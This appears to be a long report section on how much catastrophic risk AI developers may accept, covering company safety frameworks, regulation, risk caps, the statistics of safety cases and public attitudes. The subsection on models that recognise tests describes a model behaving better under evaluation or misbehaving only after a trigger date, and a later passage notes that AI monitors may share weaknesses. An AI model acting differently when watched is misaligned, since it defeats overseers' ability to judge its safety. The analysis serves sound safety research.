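Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Companies have since published frameworks that specify which capabilities would trigger which safeguards, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes.

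Some of these capability thresholds are quite precise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, includes one for the automation of AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic will also count it as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. These numbers measure what AI can do but don't measure how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

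Anthropic gives no maximum probability of catastrophe for any of its thresholds. For AI that could help people make biological weapons, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Suppose terrorists have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year without AI. One reader might call an increase of a tenth significant, and another might tolerate anything short of a doubling. The second reader would accept up to ten times as much extra risk.

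Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) says on its website that these reports "quantify risk", but the policy requires only an "overall risk assessment", which need not be a number. The company must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent. OpenAI scored 33, Google DeepMind scored 20, and the median was 18. The criteria come from a proposal by some of the same researchers and draw on industries with decades of practice, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. But no company gave a probability and a severity for the most risk it would accept, and that finding doesn't depend on the scoring.

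OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. It set no criteria for accepting the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

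The main advantage of capability thresholds is that companies can test whether a model has reached them. Nobody can observe a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, but researchers can check whether a model can complete the steps of a cyberattack. But capability is only a proxy for risk, as Ziosi and colleagues argue. The same model is more dangerous if more people want to misuse it or if its potential victims have weaker defences, and a test of the model won't detect either change.

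### Marginal risk

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

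This is reasoning about marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. It is good decision theory up to a point, because expected utility theory also compares options. A company should therefore ask how much its own choice changes the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 10 per cent whether or not the company releases its model, the release adds nothing to it.

The result depends on the baseline, however, and Ziosi and colleagues find that companies use many, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. If the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can grow even though each company's contribution looks small. Suppose companies release 50 models between them, and each adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe. The chance has then risen by five percentage points, although every company could truthfully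 say that its latest model made little difference.

Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks are unavoidable only for a company acting alone, because a government could restrain all the companies at once. In Gan's model of three racing companies, restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

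Anthropic has some safeguards against abuse of the marginal risk argument. It must report absolute risk as well as marginal risk. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

### What the law requires

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must set a limit on the risk they will accept, which need not be a number, and leave a safety margin in case their tests miss something, the model later improves or the safeguards fail. They may give their risk estimates as probabilities, but Ziosi and colleagues note that they may also use words, such as "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact.

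California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each time they violate them. This may discourage companies from being specific. A company that promised to keep the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 could be fined for exceeding that limit, while a broken promise to avoid "unacceptable" risk would be hard to prove.

There is no federal limit either. In September 2026, six leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't restrict how fast they develop AI. In his model, if companies kept racing, making each one use a quarter of its computing power for safety would reduce the risk only from 75 to 53.6 per cent.

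OpenAI agrees that companies should not decide alone. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, it argues that democratic governments must determine the rules and safeguards. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI for describing in far more detail how federal law would override state laws than how anyone would define or measure the thresholds.

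The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government set binding standards on a fixed cycle, examine developers and penalise those that fall short. These standards could include a maximum probability of catastrophe, as aviation standards do.

### A cap of 1 per cent a month

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) proposes a way to set and enforce a numerical limit on risk. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as employees at each leading AI company. The assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a future period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and cap the average, for example at 1 per cent a month.

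The example starts from the 18-month scenario in the last section, with its 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project guesses that its scheme could reduce this to about 40 per cent without letting China overtake the United States. If three companies each run a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42 per cent

A monthly cap doesn't limit the total risk, though. If the scheme slowed development and the 18 months became 30, three companies at the cap would run a total risk of 60 per cent. To keep the total at 40 per cent, the cap would have to be about 0.57 per cent a month.

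Here is how the cap compares with the older limits:

| Limit | As stated | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear plant, "broadly acceptable" | Below 1 in a million a year | 0.0001% |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 0.0009%, flying nonstop |
| UK nuclear plant, "unacceptable" | Above 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.01% |
| AI cap, one company | 1% a month | 11% |
| AI cap, three companies | 1% a month each | 30% |

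At a relative risk aversion of 2, Jones's planner would accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in exchange for 10 per cent growth. The three companies would reach that limit in less than two months.

The AI Futures Project itself calls the cap "enormously high". It based the figure on how far the United States could reduce the risk on its own, rather than on how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. In effect, this is ALARP without the upper limit. That may be the best a single government can do, but meeting the cap would not show that a company's work was safe enough to continue.

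The AI Futures Project would start with rules simpler than a risk cap. One would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. Auditors could check this without estimating any probabilities. A risk cap is harder to enforce, but it would reward a company for choosing a safer, less efficient design, and it would let development continue wherever there was a strong case that it was safe.

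In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests something similar for a project run by the US government. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and development would stop if the risk passed a set threshold, though she doesn't propose a figure for it.

### The odds that insiders give

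Some people who have worked at AI companies put the chance of catastrophe far above the limits for aircraft and nuclear plants. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopted his plan for slowing AI down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* likens this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries a similar risk, about 17 per cent, and Howard's 25-year-old would refuse that gamble for any prize.

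These estimates are personal judgements about different events. Amodei's phrase could cover disasters that most people survive, and neither figure has a clear deadline. If we spread Kokotajlo's 15 per cent evenly over 20 years, it is about 0.8 per cent a year, or 80 times the level that is unacceptable for a British nuclear plant. The risk would still be above that level even if his estimate were 50 times too high.

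Someone can give odds like these and keep building AI without being inconsistent. Kokotajlo thinks every alternative to his plan is worse, and the head of a company might believe the risk would be higher if the company stopped. This is the marginal argument again, and it still doesn't show that the risk is acceptable if all the companies could stop together. Many employees seem to want that option. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development.

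### Should regulators set a number?

A company that releases a model accepts some chance of catastrophe, even if it never says how much. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a stated limit, outsiders can't judge how much risk the company has accepted or notice when it becomes less strict. A numerical estimate also lets people add up the risk across companies. If ten companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is about 1 in 100, which nobody could work out if each company only called its own risk "low".

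The main objection is that the estimates would be too unreliable, because there have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that analysts can't assign probabilities to disasters they haven't thought of. It proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group estimate their likelihood and damage, as insurance underwriters do. This would probably uncover some neglected dangers, but the probabilities would still be judgements. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single figure can hide this uncertainty.

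Uncertainty about a risk matters less when the estimates are far from the limit. If assessors' estimates of a company's risk ranged from 0.1 to 10 per cent a year, the highest would be 100 times the lowest, but even the lowest would exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000 (0.01 per cent).

When a company's estimated risk is closer to the limit, the method of combining estimates could decide whether the company complies. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 3 per cent. The company would break a 1 per cent cap based on the average estimate, 1.2 per cent, but not based on the median, 0.5 per cent. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to pressure the most pessimistic assessor. The AI Futures Project expects such pressure and also worries that a government could use biased estimates to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove the bias.

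Regulators could reduce these problems by using probabilities to set the capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues find this approach in some recent research. A regulator would first choose a maximum chance of catastrophe. Experts would then work out which abilities, combined with which safeguards, would push the risk above that limit, and companies would test their models for those abilities. The experts could publish their reasoning and revise it as circumstances changed, instead of producing a new estimate under pressure before every release.

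This seems better than a capability threshold alone or a monthly vote on the probability of extinction. It would still depend on the experts' estimates, which might be good enough to enforce a limit of 1 in 100. Enforcing a limit of 1 in a billion would require far stronger evidence.

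## Can a safety case show that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance?

Chanel told his colleagues the odds in the pill experiment, but an AI company has to estimate the odds of a catastrophe itself. Its safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough) can be no better than that estimate.

### Three billion trials

The most direct evidence is a long run of tests without a failure. Suppose each test is independent and has a chance p of failure. The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after such a run, set this equal to 5 per cent:

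(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to exp(−np), so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

At 95 per cent confidence, it takes 30,000 tests without a failure to support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of failure, and three billion to support a limit of one in a billion.

If the limit is one in a billion per year, each trial is a year, so the company would need three billion years of safe operation. Counting each chatbot answer as a trial would produce trials much faster, since people send chatbots billions of requests a day, but the limit would then apply to each answer instead of each year. At a billion answers a day, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per answer means one failure a day on average.

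Software engineers faced this problem with aircraft software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that if you start with no opinion about a program's reliability and watch it run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of failing within the same amount of time again. You would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance that it will run for a billion more.

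*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies until one failed would take 114 years. The paper allows one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to 1.3 years. Such fast testing might help with a safeguard that rarely has to act, but not with an AI agent that works on a task for days.

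Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also add a new fault, so tests passed before the fix are weaker evidence that the program is safe after it. AI companies replace whole models, which makes old tests even less informative.

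A developer's good record does surprisingly little to show that its next system is safe. If all n systems produced by a method have been safe, and we had no opinion about the method beforehand, the chance that the next one is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 safe models in a row, there is still a 1 in 22 chance that the next is unsafe.

When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours excluded software faults. Aircraft makers did not show that their software met the limit, and regulators instead approved it on the basis of good engineering practice. Aviation is therefore a weaker precedent for a numerical limit on AI than it first appears.

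Cheap computing has since made far more simulated testing possible. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the test results makes mistakes. They also reject a single numerical limit for all software, since a few lines of code in a nuclear plant's shutdown system are much easier to check than an air traffic control network.

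### What if the argument is wrong?

A company could try to reach a lower figure by reasoning about how its system works. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why we shouldn't take such a figure at face value. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The chance we care about is

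P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

Suppose a safety case claims a risk of one in a billion. We think there is a 1 per cent chance that the case contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

The case supports a risk estimate of about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the second term, so lowering the claimed figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

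Here is the total risk for a case that claims one in a billion, under other assumptions:

| Chance that the case is flawed | Total if a flaw means a 1 in 1,000 risk | Total if a flaw means a 1 in 10 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 10 million |

The last column may be more realistic for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", and the insiders in the last section gave 15 and 25 per cent. If the risk without a sound safety case is 1 in 10, even a 1 per cent chance of a flaw contributes a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

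A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw does not seem too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, although lives depend on it. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

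When a claimed risk is already close to zero, there is hardly any room for the true risk to be lower, so Ord and colleagues reject the objection that a flaw could just as well mean the risk is lower than claimed. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Their main example revises a claim of one in a billion to one in a million. If there is a 90 per cent chance that this revision is wrong, the risk is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the original claim.

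The formula depends on P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. A flawed proof can still have a true conclusion, and an arithmetic mistake in a safety case doesn't make the system dangerous. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a claim of one in a billion is unsupported than for finding the right number.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

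Physicists had to make such a case around 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York switched on its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared the collider could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched until it consumed the planet. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a panel of physicists concluded that theory "firmly excluded" such a disaster and that observations also ruled it out.

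The observations were of cosmic rays, which have been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years. If those collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago and more stars should be exploding. These collisions gave the physicists far more trials than anyone could run in a laboratory. A second group used the rate of exploding stars to put the risk below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life.

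Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that with six billion people on Earth, that bound allows for 120 expected deaths, and that no government would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. The panel's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, allows for 60,000 expected deaths.

Kent also found that the physicists had misread their own numbers. The second group wrote that its bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Over that time, a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade adds up to a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth. In the first version of its report, the panel wrote that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It removed the phrase after Kent complained.

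These figures are upper bounds, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. But he objects that a bound is reassuring only if we would accept a risk that high. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he noted that the bounds could fail if strangelets had certain properties, and the panel later accepted this point.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the second group's argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the argument is meant to establish. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning about cosmic rays. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.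 Their corrected bound on the risk was still below one in a trillion a year, so the collider appears to have been safe despite the flaw.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that its Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a probability that low.

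### Measuring rare failures in AI models

AI researchers have begun to measure failures too rare for ordinary tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an e-mail that tricks people into revealing their bank details. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

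Sampling that many answers takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. This lets them estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. By the 3/n rule, 500 harmless answers from the original model would show only that the rate was below 0.6 per cent.

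The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. If the reduction were the same for a one-in-a-billion failure rate, a company would still need 150 to 300 million samples for each request. The reduction might be larger for rarer failures, but the experiments don't show this. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a low rate for one request is weak evidence of a low rate for a similar one.

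In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones (not the economist), Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst request a model receives after release will be. They measure how likely each test request is to produce a harmful output, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. The worst of 1,000 requests is usually more dangerous than the worst of 100, and the increase follows a regular pattern. They transform the probabilities, fit a line to those of the ten most dangerous requests, and extend the line to larger numbers of requests.

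When researchers used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. A company could use forecasts this accurate to see that a model needs more work, but not to show that the model meets a strict limit. The researchers tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and assumed that people would make the same kinds of requests after release as in the tests.

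Much else would also have to happen before a harmful answer led to a catastrophe. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants, breaks an accident into steps and estimates the chance of each. Ziosi and colleagues point to two 2025 proposals that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI. Such methods can show where a safeguard would help most, but they need a probability for every step, and for AI most of these would be guesses. Littlewood and Strigini add that conventional assessments cover parts that break but leave out design mistakes. A model has no parts that wear out, so most of its dangerous failures are the kind these assessments miss.

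### How confident can a safety case be?

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that safety claims are rarely certain, so engineers should treat their confidence in a claim formally. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to part of a safety case that a model couldn't help anyone carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95 per cent confidence in the whole part required 99.3 per cent confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They doubted that anyone could be this confident in judgements about the future, and a full safety case would have many more components.

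Even 95 per cent confidence is a modest target. To reduce the total doubt to one in a billion, a company would have to keep its doubt about each of the seven components to about one in seven billion.

Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the individual probabilities with a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates through a structured process. In their version, language models act as the experts. Other people can repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning, which makes it better than one employee's hunch. But models trained on similar data may share blind spots, and repeating the procedure won't reveal them. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to quantify confidence, though they thought that trying to do so improved the safety case.

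### When a model can recognise a test

All the statistical methods above assume that tests resemble real use. That assumption fails if a model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does. Drivers slow down when they see a police car, so you could take a million speed readings from marked police cars and still learn little about how people drive on an empty road. More readings would only give you a more precise estimate of how fast people drive near police cars.

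If a model recognised 99 per cent of tests, only one test in a hundred would be informative, and the company would need 300 billion trials instead of three billion. If it recognised all of them, no number of tests would be enough. The company usually doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises, so it can't correct the 3/n bound. Importance sampling doesn't solve this, because it estimates how the original model responds to the test request, which may not be how it responds to a real one.

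The trials may also not be independent. Millions of copies of a model may run at once, all with the same flaws. If the model misbehaves only after a certain date or news event, a billion clean tests from before then are closer to one trial than to a billion. Real attackers also change their requests until something works, which a fixed set of tests doesn't capture.

### When do independent safeguards help?

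Engineers have a good reply to much of this. If they can combine several safeguards, they don't need to test the whole system enough to show a one-in-a-billion failure rate. Three safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times will all fail together once in a billion times, and 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to support the figure for each safeguard.

The multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently. That can be a reasonable assumption for hardware, and Butler and Finelli give the example of components in separate cases with separate power supplies. It is often not reasonable for software. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain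 that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail.

Two AI monitors trained on similar data could have the same weakness. If one attack in 100,000 fools all three safeguards, the combined failure rate is at least 1 in 100,000, even if multiplying their separate failure rates gives a much lower number. Testing directly for shared failures runs into the original problem that they may be too rare to observe.

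Separate arguments can reduce the chance of a flaw in the same way. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, as Ord and colleagues describe it, had three layers. Several theories imply that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If one didn't evaporate, it could be dangerous only if it lost its electric charge, which known physics suggests it wouldn't. Even if both arguments failed, black holes that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

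If each argument had an independent 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe were then 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be about one in a billion. But if there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in an assumption that all three share, the total would be at least 1 in 10 million. Kent made a similar point about the earlier collider, where the evidence from the Moon and stars relied partly on the theory it was meant to support. AI developers also have no evidence comparable to the cosmic-ray record.

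Structural arguments work best for simple systems. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler write that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if few components interact and their failures affect each other in simple ways. One promising design pairs a complex system with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. Burns and Littlewood extend this approach in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. It doesn't require measuring how often the main system and the backup fail together. If the main system fails once in 10,000 times and the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault, multiplying these probabilities gives a failure rate of 1 in 10 million.

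For the simple backup, an AI company could use a physical switch that cuts power to its computers. The switch might almost never fail, but it would help only if somebody noticed the danger in time, and it couldn't take back a weapon design the model had already given to a terrorist.

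## Should the pill result change the limits AI developers set?

No company could show today that its AI had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, so a limit that strict would amount to a ban. Anyone using Chanel's survey to defend that limit would have to claim that the public would refuse the risks of AI, that refusing them is rational, or that developers must respect even an irrational refusal.

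### Would the public refuse?

Many people think the risk from AI is tens of millions of times larger than the risk from the pill, and nobody is offering each member of the public a million francs to accept it. It seems that people who refuse the pill should refuse AI even more firmly.

But most of the people who refused the pill presumably take larger risks whenever they drive, so their answers don't reveal a general limit on the risks they will tolerate. Many may have objected to being paid to risk their lives, and nobody pays the public to live with AI. Chanel also asked people about risks to their own lives, and people seem to judge risks to society differently. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40 per cent of Americans called generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23 per cent called it that risky for themselves.

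Polls about AI itself are better evidence. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US adults and found that 42 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, while 17 per cent expected a positive one. It also found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59 per cent wanted strict regulation and 25 per cent minimal. Of the 1,007 likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The Institute is an advocacy group, and support for oversight in its poll ranged from 59 to 78 per cent depending on how the question was worded.

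People are more divided about whether AI is worth its risks. In Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), 35 per cent agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, 37 per cent disagreed, and the rest did neither.

None of these questions measured what chance of catastrophe people would accept. Someone who wants strict regulation might accept a limit of 1 in 1,000 or insist on 1 in a billion.

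Weak evidence suggests that many people tolerate risks they believe to be large. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that the median American in its earlier research put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15 per cent, although the most common answer was about 1 per cent. If the people Verasight polled held the same views, at least half of them would put the chance at 15 per cent or more. Only 37 per cent of them denied that the benefits outweigh the risks, so at least 13 per cent would see a risk that large without concluding that AI isn't worth it. People probably don't think carefully about answers like these, but the answers give no sign that the public's limit is anywhere near one in a billion.

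### Is it rational to refuse the risks of AI?

Someone who would take the pill can still rationally refuse the risks of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites, for comparison, a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 per cent and the average was 16.2 per cent.

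A 5 per cent chance of death is one lethal pill in a pile of 20. Suppose someone values their life at $5 million and every dollar of the prize counts the same. A million francs, or about $170,000, then makes up for a chance of death of at most

170,000 / (5,000,000 + 170,000) ≈ 3.3 per cent

or one lethal pill in 30. This person should swallow a pill from Chanel's pile of a billion without hesitation and refuse one from a pile of 20 for the same prize. They can therefore think that Chanel's refusers were irrational and still object to AI.

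The same can be true of a planner who chooses for everyone, since 5 per cent is just above the 4.9 per cent limit in Jones's model at a relative risk aversion of 2. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all unless the risk can be eliminated, though their conclusion depends on the very high value they give to life.

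Most of the disagreement about AI is therefore about how large the risk is. AI fails every limit discussed so far if Yampolskiy is right, but may pass most of them if LeCun is. Lowering the limit from 1 in 10,000 to one in a billion doesn't change the result for a 5 per cent risk, which exceeds both.

### Risks that people didn't choose

Chanel's colleagues could refuse the pill and carry on as before, but nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Some of the people at risk may also gain little from AI. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 48 per cent ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, but 64 per cent feared that it would cost people their jobs.

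Refusing the pill seems irrational only because people are paid a million francs to take it. Under expected utility theory, someone who gains nothing should refuse any chance of death, because there is no benefit to set against it. This is the best argument for stricter limits on AI, and it doesn't depend on the pill experiment.

The size of the wrong still depends on the probability. At $5 million per statistical life, a one-in-a-billion chance of death costs each person half a cent, or $40 million for all eight billion people. A company could in principle compensate everyone. A 5 per cent chance costs $250,000 each, or $2,000 trillion in total, which is more than ten times what the world produces in a year. (People in poorer countries would ask for less money, but only because they have less.)

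A rule against imposing any risk without consent would also forbid driving past a pedestrian or flying over a house. So we need a way to decide how much risk a company may impose on people who haven't agreed to it.

### Buchak's rule for strangers

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) starts with an acquaintance who has hurt his shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would slightly relieve a pulled muscle and do nothing for a spasm. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him unless you know that he would take the risk. By contrast, if you were buying him ice cream and didn't know which flavour he liked, you could just pick one.

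From cases like this she derives the Risk Principle: when you choose for someone else, you should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, unless you know their attitude is different. AI developers don't know the attitudes of most of the people they put at risk, so the principle would require developers to be very cautious.

How cautious developers should be depends on how much risk aversion is reasonable. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) suggests that caring about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable, though she calls this figure very speculative. It corresponds roughly to setting her weighting function to r(p) = p^2.5, which gives the worst 1 per cent of outcomes 2.5 per cent of the weight and the worst 5 per cent of outcomes 12 per cent.

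She applies this to a choice between two climate policies. For future people, unrestricted emissions carry a 5 per cent chance of a disaster with utility −10,000 and otherwise yield 500. Strict limits reduce the chance of disaster to 1 per cent but otherwise yield 0. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected utility, −25 against −100. With Buchak's weights, unrestricted emissions are valued at about −764 and strict limits at about −248, so strict limits rank higher.

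The same weights have much less effect on the pill. This table compares them with ordinary expected utility, using the earlier models with a relative risk aversion of 2 for the two AI cases:

| Decision | Expected utility | Buchak's cautious weights |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest payment for the pill | 0.5 cents | 1.25 cents |
| Highest chance of extinction for a tenfold rise in consumption | 13% | 5.4% |
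| Highest chance of extinction for 10% growth (Jones) | 4.9% | 2.0% |

Under Buchak's principle, you would accept Chanel's pill on a stranger's behalf. She rules out looking only at the worst outcome, and she thinks it is unreasonable to always stay at home for fear of a car accident. For AI, her principle makes the limits about two and a half times as strict. This matters when a company's estimated risk is a few per cent, but the limits are still far above one in a billion.

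Buchak admits that she can't explain why people may blame us for taking too much risk on their behalf but not for taking too little. In her example, a driver discovers that the back seatbelts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without seatbelts, but not to fix them first and arrive late. The comparison with AI is weak because the passengers lose only a few minutes, whereas someone who dies of a disease that AI would have cured has a much better complaint about excessive caution. A developer who follows Buchak's principle should therefore count such deaths among the bad outcomes of waiting.

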